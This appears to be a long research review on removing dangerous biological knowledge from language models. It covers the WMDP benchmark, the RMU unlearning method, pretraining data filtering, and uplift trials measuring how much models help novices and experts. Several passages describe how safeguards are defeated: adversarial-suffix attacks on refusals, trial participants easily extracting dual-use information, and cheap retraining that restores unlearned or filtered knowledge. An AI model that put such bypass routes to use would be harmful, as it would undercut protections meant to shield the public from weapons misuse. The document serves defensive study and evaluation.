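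They addressed both problems with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are about biology and the rest are about cybersecurity and chemistry. It is called a proxy because the questions are meant to cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, so that a model's score indicates how much dangerous knowledge it has without the questions revealing any. Similarly, to find out whether someone knows the bakery's ginger biscuit recipe, one could ask how ginger affects dough or why a baker might rest it overnight. A person who can answer 50 such questions probably knows a good deal about making the biscuits, but the questions would not enable anyone else to make them.

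Specialists judged by their own standards whether a question was sensitive, and Li and colleagues immediately excluded any question that one of them flagged. Two more specialists checked every biology and chemistry question. Lawyers then helped to assess the set against US export rules, which restrict the publication of some technical information.

This process removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private and used to test whether the public questions were a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. They gave both sets to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after removing the dangerous knowledge from it. Each time, it scored similarly on the public and private questions. This is encouraging because removing knowledge using only the public questions seems to affect the more dangerous knowledge too. But they tested only one model, and both sets of questions came from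 the same writing process, so the sets may resemble each other more than either resembles what an attacker would need.

A multiple-choice test also measures mainly recall, so it gives little evidence of how well a model would criticise an attacker's plan. Li and colleagues say that some questions cover tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot an experiment, but choosing the right explanation from four is much easier than working out what has gone wrong in a real laboratory.

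### How the unlearning method works

Li and colleagues call their method Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. A language model processes text in layers. For each word or part of a word, a layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. RMU changes the model so that the activations become useless when the text is about a dangerous subject.

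The method needs two collections of text. The "forget" collection for biology consisted of the scientific papers from which the test questions had been written. The "retain" collection was ordinary text from Wikipedia. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to do two things there at once:

forget loss = average of ‖new activations − c·u‖² on dangerous text

retain loss = average of ‖new activations − original activations‖² on ordinary text

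total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

u is a fixed random direction, and c determines how far the activations should move in that direction. The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. Training minimizes the total loss, and a larger α puts more weight on keeping activations on ordinary text unchanged.

Suppose the layer produced only two numbers for each word. Training might push a word in a dangerous paper from (1, 2) towards a target c·u of (60, 80), while a word in a Wikipedia article that started at (2, 1) should stay near (2, 1). The later layers have learned to work with numbers of the usual size, so they can't process numbers dozens of times larger very well. Li and colleagues found that the size was what mattered, because an earlier version of the method steered activations in a carefully chosen direction and a random one worked just as well.

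RMU adjusts only three layers, so it takes far less compute than repeating pretraining on filtered data. But changing so few layers also makes it doubtful that the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues themselves wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### What the models lost

Li and colleagues compared three open models' scores before and after applying RMU. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school, university and professional subjects. All scores are percentages, and random guessing would give 25.

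| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, college biology | MMLU, virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

The fall in WMDP biology is even larger than it looks, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the answers right. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, then

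score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

For Yi-34B, this gives a k of about 0.67 before unlearning and 0.08 after. The number of questions it could answer without guessing fell from roughly 850 of the 1,273 to fewer than 100, while its score on the general exam fell by only two points.

Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The one that removed the most biology knowledge lowered the biology score only to 43.8, and it also lowered the MMLU score by about seven points. Another left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

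The virology scores in the last column are less encouraging, because two of the models ended up near chance on MMLU questions about ordinary virology. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU had removed introductory knowledge it should have left alone. They had prepared a collection of harmless biology papers to prevent this, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia text, because papers too similar to the dangerous ones could teach the model the same things again. They did not use RMU on chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the damage to the models' general abilities.

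RMU's training data did not include the WMDP questions, but it did include the papers on which the biology questions were based. The models may have scored low partly because they lost the content of those papers, and they might have retained more of the same kind of knowledge from other sources.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the models still contained the knowledge but no longer showed it in their answers. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the models' activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They then tried an automated attack on one biology question and one cybersecurity question, adding odd-looking text to the request until the model complied. The attack worked on the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, while the altered version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Two questions are a very small sample, but the results suggest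 that RMU does more than train a model to refuse.

When Li and colleagues retrained an altered model on the cybersecurity texts it was supposed to have forgotten, its score recovered. They did not report the same test for biology, but there is no obvious reason to expect that knowledge to be harder to restore. They designed RMU for models that the developer hosts, and said that it did not stop people from retraining an open one.

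### Shared people and shared citations

Several of the WMDP paper's more than 50 authors had taken part in the earlier work. OpenAI thanked three of them, Steven Basart, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, for testing GPT-4. Four others, Anjali Gopal, Nathan Helm-Burger, Lennart Justen and Kevin Esvelt, had worked on the October 2023 experiment with the altered Llama 2 model. Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, had also conceived the class exercise and drafted the paper about it.

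These three GPT-4 testers may have looked for a remedy partly because they saw something alarming in testing, but OpenAI did not publish the testers' fields, so nobody outside the project can say whether the three tested biology. Hendrycks's public comments about the testing concerned giving models access to the internet.

Li and colleagues argue that a model without dangerous knowledge is safe even when someone gets past its refusals, and they credit the point to Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. That paper came out in September 2021, before GPT-4 existed and 11 months before OpenAI began recruiting testers for it.

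In June 2023, the same month as the class-exercise paper, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside warned in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI assistants could give "orders of magnitude more people" the skills to make biological weapons. Hendrycks and Mazeika's time with GPT-4 may well have strengthened this concern, though the overview also covered many other dangers.

The citations suggest a weaker connection than the names do. Soice and colleagues cited OpenAI's technical report once, for the general claim that language models make expertise easier to obtain. Their case for data filtering cited neither the weapons findings nor OpenAI's remark about latent capabilities. The students did use GPT-4, however, so the model probably influenced the proposal more than the report did. Anthropic's post appeared too late to have influenced the proposal.

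Li and colleagues cited the same OpenAI report when they used GPT-4 as a comparison, which scored 82.2 per cent on the biology questions. They cited it again as evidence that OpenAI gave selected researchers versions with fewer restrictions. Their references include OpenAI's 2024 study of uplift, its web page on preparing for severe risks and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but not the Claude 2 model card or Anthropic's account of its biosecurity testing. They also omit the class-exercise paper, even though Esvelt worked on both papers.

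If the company reports had been the main reason for the WMDP project, its authors would probably have cited the weapons findings somewhere in the argument for removal, even though researchers don't always cite what influenced them. Some may also have had little need to read the reports, because they had worked on GPT-4 or with Esvelt.

### The argument in five steps

Soice and colleagues and Li and colleagues make much the same case, although they would remove the knowledge at different stages:

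1. Language models hold knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.
2. Training a model to refuse leaves this knowledge in place.
3. Some people who intend harm will get past the refusals.
4. Developers can remove the knowledge without losing too much useful biology.
5. Developers should therefore remove it.

The 2023 reports support the claim that models hold dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's testers obtained hard-to-find information from GPT-4, and Anthropic's experts sometimes got specialist-level answers. OpenAI's remark about latent capabilities supports the claim that refusal training leaves the knowledge in place.

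The reports only partly support the claim that people will get past the refusals. OpenAI acknowledged that users could still do this, and Anthropic's experts had to learn how, but neither company described anyone who had done it to make a weapon. The students at MIT and the participants in the Llama 2 experiment were pretending. Still, it would be strange to wait for a real case, and beginners managed it easily, which is a decent reason to expect that a determined attacker could.

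The weakest part of the argument is the premise that developers can separate dangerous biology from useful biology, and neither company reported any evidence for it. The four steps that OpenAI recommended to other developers at the end of the GPT-4 card included several layers of protection, among them "changes to the model itself", but OpenAI did not mention removing knowledge. The support for this premise comes from the PubMed estimate, which nobody could check, and the WMDP results, which are good for biology as a whole but poor for virology.

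Li and colleagues suggest a way to limit the loss to legitimate researchers. A developer could offer the public a model without the knowledge and, after identity checks, give approved researchers the full version under strict rules. A vaccine laboratory would then lose only some time to paperwork. But the full model would still exist, so the developer would have to guard it and decide whom to trust. The identity checks are much the same as the customer checks that defenders of refusals had recommended.

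The conclusion also requires a premise that the list omits, that the knowledge makes a real difference to an attacker. If the hard part is obtaining equipment or learning to use it, removing information may achieve little. Li and colleagues give three replies: laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce these practical obstacles in future, some kinds of knowledge help people get around them, and knowing about more dangerous threats raises the expected harm even if most attempts still fail.

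The outsourcing argument is the most persuasive, because it doesn't depend on a model teaching anyone hands-on lab skills. But all three replies are about what might happen, and Li and colleagues did not test whether people with access to the knowledge did anything better than people without it.

A reader could also accept the whole argument about latent knowledge and still prefer to rely on monitoring and account bans. Whether the benefits of removal outweigh its drawbacks depends on how many dangerous users monitoring would miss, and in 2023 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a figure for this.

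### Other reasons for the idea

Researchers might have proposed removing biological knowledge in 2023 or 2024 even if no company had tested for it. Developers were already filtering training data for other reasons, so it would have been easy to suggest filtering out biological knowledge too. OpenAI had filtered the training data for GPT-4, and a 2021 paper by Ngo and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite, described a way to filter out harmful text.

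OpenAI mainly targeted erotic text, though, which is much easier to recognise than a dangerous biology paper. Its filter shows that developers could remove documents on a large scale, but is little evidence of whether they could choose the right ones.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) traces unlearning to privacy and copyright, where the aim is to undo the influence of particular training data. For example, a company asked to delete a person's records would also have to deal with a model that had learned from them. Computer scientists were writing about how to make systems forget by 2015. In autumn 2023, other researchers published a method for making a language model forget the Harry Potter books.

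Li and colleagues adopted the name and some of the techniques, but their task was harder. Someone removing a customer's address knows exactly what to remove, whereas Li and colleagues had a limited sample of dangerous papers and wanted the model to lose a whole area of knowledge, including facts outside the sample. They also drew on another recent line of research, in which several of them had taken part, on controlling a model by changing its activations. RMU would have been much harder to invent two years earlier, regardless of what the GPT-4 testers found.

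Politics probably helped too. The Center for AI Safety, the US non-profit that Hendrycks directs, opened its announcement of WMDP with the White House's October 2023 executive order on AI and its warning about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, not with GPT-4 or Claude. The companies' warnings may have influenced the order, since Amodei had testified to the Senate three months earlier and Anthropic had been briefing officials. If so, the reports influenced the project indirectly, by making governments want biological misuse measured.

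Open weights were another reason to remove the knowledge itself, because users can train a downloaded model to stop refusing. Gopal and colleagues had studied this problem, and four of them then worked on WMDP, so it was very likely part of their motivation. But for open models, Li and colleagues could promise only that attackers would not find the knowledge in the version they downloaded.

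## Did later trials show that models' information helps people?

Controlled trials have found that language models can help people a lot with written biology problems, but the largest trial in a real laboratory found at most a modest benefit for beginners. This matters for the case for removing dangerous knowledge, because a developer gains little by removing information that would not have helped an attacker.

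The 2023 accounts couldn't show whether models' information helps people, because none of them had a proper comparison group with only internet access, but most later trials did. Researchers decided who got a model, usually at random, and in several trials the graders didn't know who had used one.

### Two trials of early models

In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, which covered creating a biological threat from first idea to release. Specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

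GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 among the experts and 0.41 among the students. None of these gains was statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance. OpenAI also suspected that completeness rose partly because models write long answers, whereas people who search the web don't write down every detail they find.

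The experts seem to have gained more than the students, as one would expect if missing facts mainly hold back people who already have the other skills. But only the experts had access to the research-only version of GPT-4 without refusals, so the trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals.

OpenAI found no sign that GPT-4 saved time. Each task took about 20 to 30 minutes on average, with or without it. The GPT-4 system card, by contrast, reported that the model had shortened research by several hours in some cases. The tasks in the trial may have been too short for such savings, or the earlier testers may have picked questions that suited the model. The participants' search histories also showed that detailed protocols were easier to find online than OpenAI had expected, which may have left GPT-4 with less to add.

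RAND, a US research institute, published the results of a planning exercise in the same month. RAND randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack on paper, using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts then judged how viable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value for the difference between the groups as 0.64. If the models had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 64 of every 100 such exercises. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and the teams had to deal with their refusals, so the exercise measured what the teams could get from the public versions, not all the knowledge the models contained.

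### Why a small trial can miss a real effect

These two trials do not rule out that the models helped. OpenAI warned that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects.

If a model doubles a home baker's chance of reproducing the ginger biscuits, from 10 to 20 per cent, a researcher who tests ten bakers with the model and ten without it should expect about two successes with the model and one without. But because the groups are so small, the group without the model will do at least as well by chance in about 38 per cent of such trials. With 1,000 bakers in each group, the researcher should expect about 200 successes with the model and 100 without, and would almost certainly see the difference.

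A non-significant result is therefore most useful together with the range of effects it leaves open. The trial is reassuring if that range runs from no effect to a tiny one, but we learn little from it if the range runs from a large reduction to a large increase.

In Anthropic's 2025 trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without one of its models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. But it describes such earlier trials as extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. In a group of eight, one unusually able person can raise the average considerably. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that even the best plan contained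 mistakes that would have made it fail.

### A larger planning trial

Gupta and several of his co-authors work at Amazon, which tested an unnamed model before releasing it. In the biology part of the trial, 139 people with a little relevant education wrote plans for an attack in an invented scenario. Forty-five used only a search engine, 49 had the model from the start, and the other 45 wrote a plan with the search engine and revised it with the model on a second day. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which people had used the model.

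Gupta and colleagues found no "material" uplift in biology, but they did find it for radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards and tested the model again. The specialists rated the instructions as expert level in 19 per cent of the model-assisted biology plans, compared with 68 per cent of the radiological plans.

The researchers had set a demanding standard for "material" uplift. On at least one measure, the improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures, and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. A model that helped people write new plans but did not improve existing ones would fail. So the result makes a large, consistent benefit in biology less likely, but does not rule out a smaller one.

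Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are specialists' guesses about what would have happened. The trial's size is still a great improvement on eight or ten people.

### Fourfold gains on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much clearer gains in February 2026. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments and worked on difficult problems that could be done entirely on a computer. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each worked in just one of these conditions, usually on a single long task. The longest tasks allowed 13 hours. The models came mostly from the first half of 2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

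Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

However, a multiple can make a low score sound impressive. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts the underlying scores at about 5 per cent without models and 17 per cent with them, which means most answers were wrong even with models. Those figures give a ratio of 3.4, which doesn't match the reported multiple, so they are probably rounded or calculated differently.

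The low scores partly reflect the format. In several of the problem sets, participants had to pick out all the correct statements from a list. If a list has five statements and a person guesses true or false for each, the chance of getting the whole question right is

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

or 3 per cent. People with only the internet were apparently doing little better than guessing, and people with models were doing clearly better.

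On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, beginners with models did better than experts who had only the internet. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had ample time. Giving both groups the same time would be more informative.

The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them. Some participants must have asked poor questions or overruled good answers. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, which supports the earlier doubts about refusals.

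A few of the study's participants found questions from two public problem sets online, and everyone knew whether they had a model. These weaknesses could have affected the result somewhat, but they probably don't explain a fourfold difference.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. A similar earlier trial had only ten participants.

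The tasks were a harmless stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, to assemble pieces of DNA, and to use cells to produce a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. They had to find their own protocols and choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed useless ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off.

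Four people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. These are 5.2 and 6.6 per cent of the two groups. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plainer account by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
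| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks but worse on the combination of three. Few people completed the combination, and two more successes in the model group would have raised its rate to 7.8 per cent and put it ahead. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

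Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes. They planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks. With the rates they actually observed, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so for the internet group this would mean

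0.066 ÷ 0.934 ≈ 0.071, doubled to 0.141

which corresponds to a success rate of about 12.4 per cent. In other words, if models had nearly doubled the success rate, the trial would probably have missed it.

The individual tasks provide somewhat better evidence, because more people succeeded at them. The largest difference was in keeping cells alive, where the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished every task early, 79.7 per cent of those with models succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without, and that difference was significant. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier. Cell culture depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, so one would not have expected information alone to help.

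Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the best guess, but no benefit or a slight disadvantage remains possible. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. People with language models also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, even when they did not finish.

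The results bear on how the ingredients of a weapon combine. If success at each core task had been independent of the others, the model group's chance of completing all three would have been

0.69 × 0.16 × 0.18 ≈ 0.02

or 2 per cent. If only the hardest task had mattered, the figure would have been 16 per cent. The actual rate of 5 per cent lies between the two, probably because people who were good at one task were often good at another. The rules contributed to this as well, since participants had to succeed with the cells before they could try to produce the virus.

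### What experts had expected

Forecasters had also overestimated the participants. On average, they expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the model group to complete the core tasks. The forecasters included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events.

In a 2026 post for METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, one of the trial's co-authors wrote that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after people saw the result and one another's predictions.

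The institute also asked forecasters what a much larger effect would mean. They thought that if a future trial showed fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely, so they evidently did not expect attacks to rise in proportion to laboratory skill. This is only opinion, from people who had just misjudged a simpler question, but it is a reminder that even a dramatic laboratory result would not measure the risk itself.

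### Why written work and laboratory work differ

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of several of these trials, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The simplest explanation is that a written problem needs only a written answer, so a beginner who trusts the model can submit what it writes. In a laboratory, the beginner still has to carry out the instructions, notice what went wrong and try again.

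Tacit knowledge is part of the explanation. How to hold a pipette, or what healthy cells look like, is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading a description. Participants in both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who used models became less convinced that the models had helped, while those without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

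A similar pattern seems to hold among professionals. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory.

But missing manual skill doesn't explain everything. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them. This step is done on a computer and requires no manual skill.

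According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right pieces. Since only 12 of them completed the task, most of the failures seemed to have happened at the bench. However, Rodriguez and colleagues found that many people had requested several pieces, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. By their count, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for the practical part could therefore be as high as

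12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41 per cent

instead of 12 ÷ 56, or about 21 per cent.

Many of the mistakes began with bad advice from the models, which helps explain why the model group did worse only on the DNA task. This also makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because a developer can correct a model's bad advice more easily than a user's poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, though they had not tested this with people in a laboratory.

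The reanalysis also has limits. The researchers point out that people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed in the lab anyway. The 29 who chose correctly may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case 41 per cent would be too high for everyone else.

The weak results could also be because participants used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at the cell task. Using the models more does not seem to have been enough, though using them better might have helped.

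The METR post therefore warns that trials may understate what people could do in the real world, where they might have months to learn to use a model and could add better tools. But the trial also made the task easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, turning off the safety classifiers and not requiring anyone to work in secret. These advantages probably raised success rates in both groups, and it is hard to say how they affected the difference between the groups.

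### Were the critics right about the baseline?

*Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, November 2023) and Peppin and colleagues (2024) both objected that the early claims lacked a proper baseline. The evidence available at the time supported their criticism. When OpenAI and RAND added a group that used only the internet, neither found a statistically significant benefit from the models, and OpenAI could not even reproduce the time savings.

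These results support the demand for a baseline more than the view that models are harmless. Both trials were too small to rule out a useful effect, and they tested models that are long out of date. According to the METR post, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The fourfold gain on computer-based problems was measured against using the internet alone, the comparison the critics had requested.

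The essay had also asked researchers to show whether missing information is a real obstacle to making a weapon, and this is still largely unclear. Hong and colleagues came closest to testing it, and their participants with models did not complete the core tasks more often than those without. But the trial showed signs that models helped at many steps, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Their advisory board included Kathleen Vogel, who had long doubted that AI could replace hands-on knowledge, so not everyone who helped design the trial expected models to be dangerous.

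Almost all of the laboratory evidence is about beginners, and the small benefit they got may not apply to trained biologists. The review mentioned earlier describes junior researchers who carried out successful gene-editing experiments using an AI system that planned the work. Such examples show that junior researchers can succeed with an AI's help, but without a comparison group they don't show how much the AI contributed.

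### What developers concluded in 2026

Anthropic later ran planning trials with trained biologists. In 2025, it reported that people with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a trial described in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, trained biologists earned 64 per cent of the available marks with a model and 37 per cent with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, unlike the gain among OpenAI's experts two years earlier. However, the specialists who assessed the plans judged none fully workable.

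The comparison with 2024 is rough because the tasks and marking schemes differ. Anthropic also designed the tests for its own models. Still, a difference of 27 percentage points is much harder to dismiss as chance than one of 0.88 points out of 10, and it supports the view that newer models give trained people substantial help with planning.

Other results from 2026 are less alarming. Amazon found no material uplift in biology, as described above. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8 per cent on a test of laboratory protocols, below an expert score of 54 per cent. A single score is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, because models can evidently beat experts on one biology test and lose to them on another.

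Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates a newer dispute over the right baseline. The company compared Beam, a large open-weight model, with another language model in a small planning trial and found no significant difference. This is a sensible way to test what Beam adds to the models people already have. But both models could be equally helpful to an attacker, so the comparison doesn't show whether Beam helps more than a search engine would.

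Good trials are also difficult to run quickly enough. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were working. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. It acknowledges that this approach fails for releases that a developer cannot reverse. Beam is one such release, and Reflection says its laboratory trials are under way.

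## Would removing knowledge deal with what the testers found?

Removing dangerous knowledge should make a model much worse at recalling obscure facts, but it does little to stop the model from using facts that a search tool supplies. GPT-4's testers reported that the model helped in both ways. They also reported that it gathered scattered facts, explained them to non-experts and criticised plans. There is less evidence about how removal would affect these abilities.

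The best evidence comes from data filtering. Unlearning is cheaper, but researchers have often recovered the supposedly unlearned knowledge with a little further training.

### A model that never read the papers

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues published probably the most thorough public test of data filtering for biology. They came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per model. The models differed only in their training data, so any difference in knowledge had to come from the filter.

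The researchers drew up a list of about 6,000 terms typical of sensitive biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data, and the rest could go to a second stage, which used a small language model to check whether the text was really about a dangerous subject. Most documents did not need this second check, so filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

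O'Brien and colleagues tried two versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the second check and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was about 8 per cent of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9 per cent in a shorter final part with more specialised text. The weak filter did the same in the main part but used the second check in the final part, where it removed 5 per cent. Both filters removed so much of the main part because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

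O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP. The test has a flaw, because always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent right, while random guessing gets only 25. Earlier WMDP results are therefore a little harder to interpret, since shrewd guessing may account for part of a high score. To deal with this, the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could get right from the options alone. They also ran a version that showed the model one answer at a time and measured the probability it assigned to each.

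In the one-answer-at-a-time version, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no notable loss of unrelated knowledge with the weak filter, but the strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, the general exam.

This is good evidence that a developer can keep a small model from learning a subject. The effect on a leading commercial model is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it got half of the WMDP biology questions right, whereas GPT-4 got 82 per cent. A more capable model might work out more of the missing knowledge from the documents that remain.

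Research on the effect of model size is fairly encouraging so far. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They found that filtering held back larger models more than smaller ones, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights.

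### Teaching the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attacker who downloads a filtered model and trains it on the missing material. They trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the scientific papers behind the WMDP questions. The filtered models improved, but at the end they still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model.

For comparison, the researchers protected an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles how a model processes dangerous text. A small amount of the same retraining removed this protection. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles removed it, though that training did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

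The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the sensitive papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring. This didn't help much and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspected that the false papers still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in rented computing, and concluded that someone could reverse the filter for less than $100. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since the filtered models had not fully caught up when O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them. But they agreed that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

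They expected the shortage of good training material to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the computing. WMDP's questions and collections of papers cost over $200,000 to make, and they thought an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a suitable collection. That estimate may be too high for someone who needs only the papers. But an attacker who can identify all the right papers already has much of the information that the filter was meant to withhold.

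Maiwald and colleagues tested a case in which the material is easy to get. They trained protein language models of up to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins. These models learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and they are among the biological design tools that worried Sandbrink. Filtering made the two largest models significantly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, although most of the loss was in one family of viruses. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on other proteins.

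Further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, and for the largest model this cost between $47 and $79. Protein sequences are available in public databases, so an attacker would not have to pay experts to collect them. Filtering therefore seems to give much better protection when the removed data are hard to find.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make retraining harder by combining a filter with active suppression. They also used medicine as a stand-in. Normal training makes a model better at predicting the next token. After every 50 normal steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting text from the medical documents they had removed.

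They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At about 1 billion weights, a model with only the filter needed 0.10 million tokens, and a model with the filter and suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. But this was still tiny compared with the roughly 20.6 billion tokens used in pretraining:

2.09 million ÷ 20.6 billion ≈ 0.0001

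or 0.01 per cent. It is also far less than the 305 million tokens that failed to restore O'Brien and colleagues' models completely. The difference is probably due partly to the tests. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, but to answer a factual question it needs the fact.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic published its own filtering experiment in the same month as O'Brien and colleagues. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Anjali Gopal, who had worked on the Llama 2 experiment and on WMDP, was a co-author.

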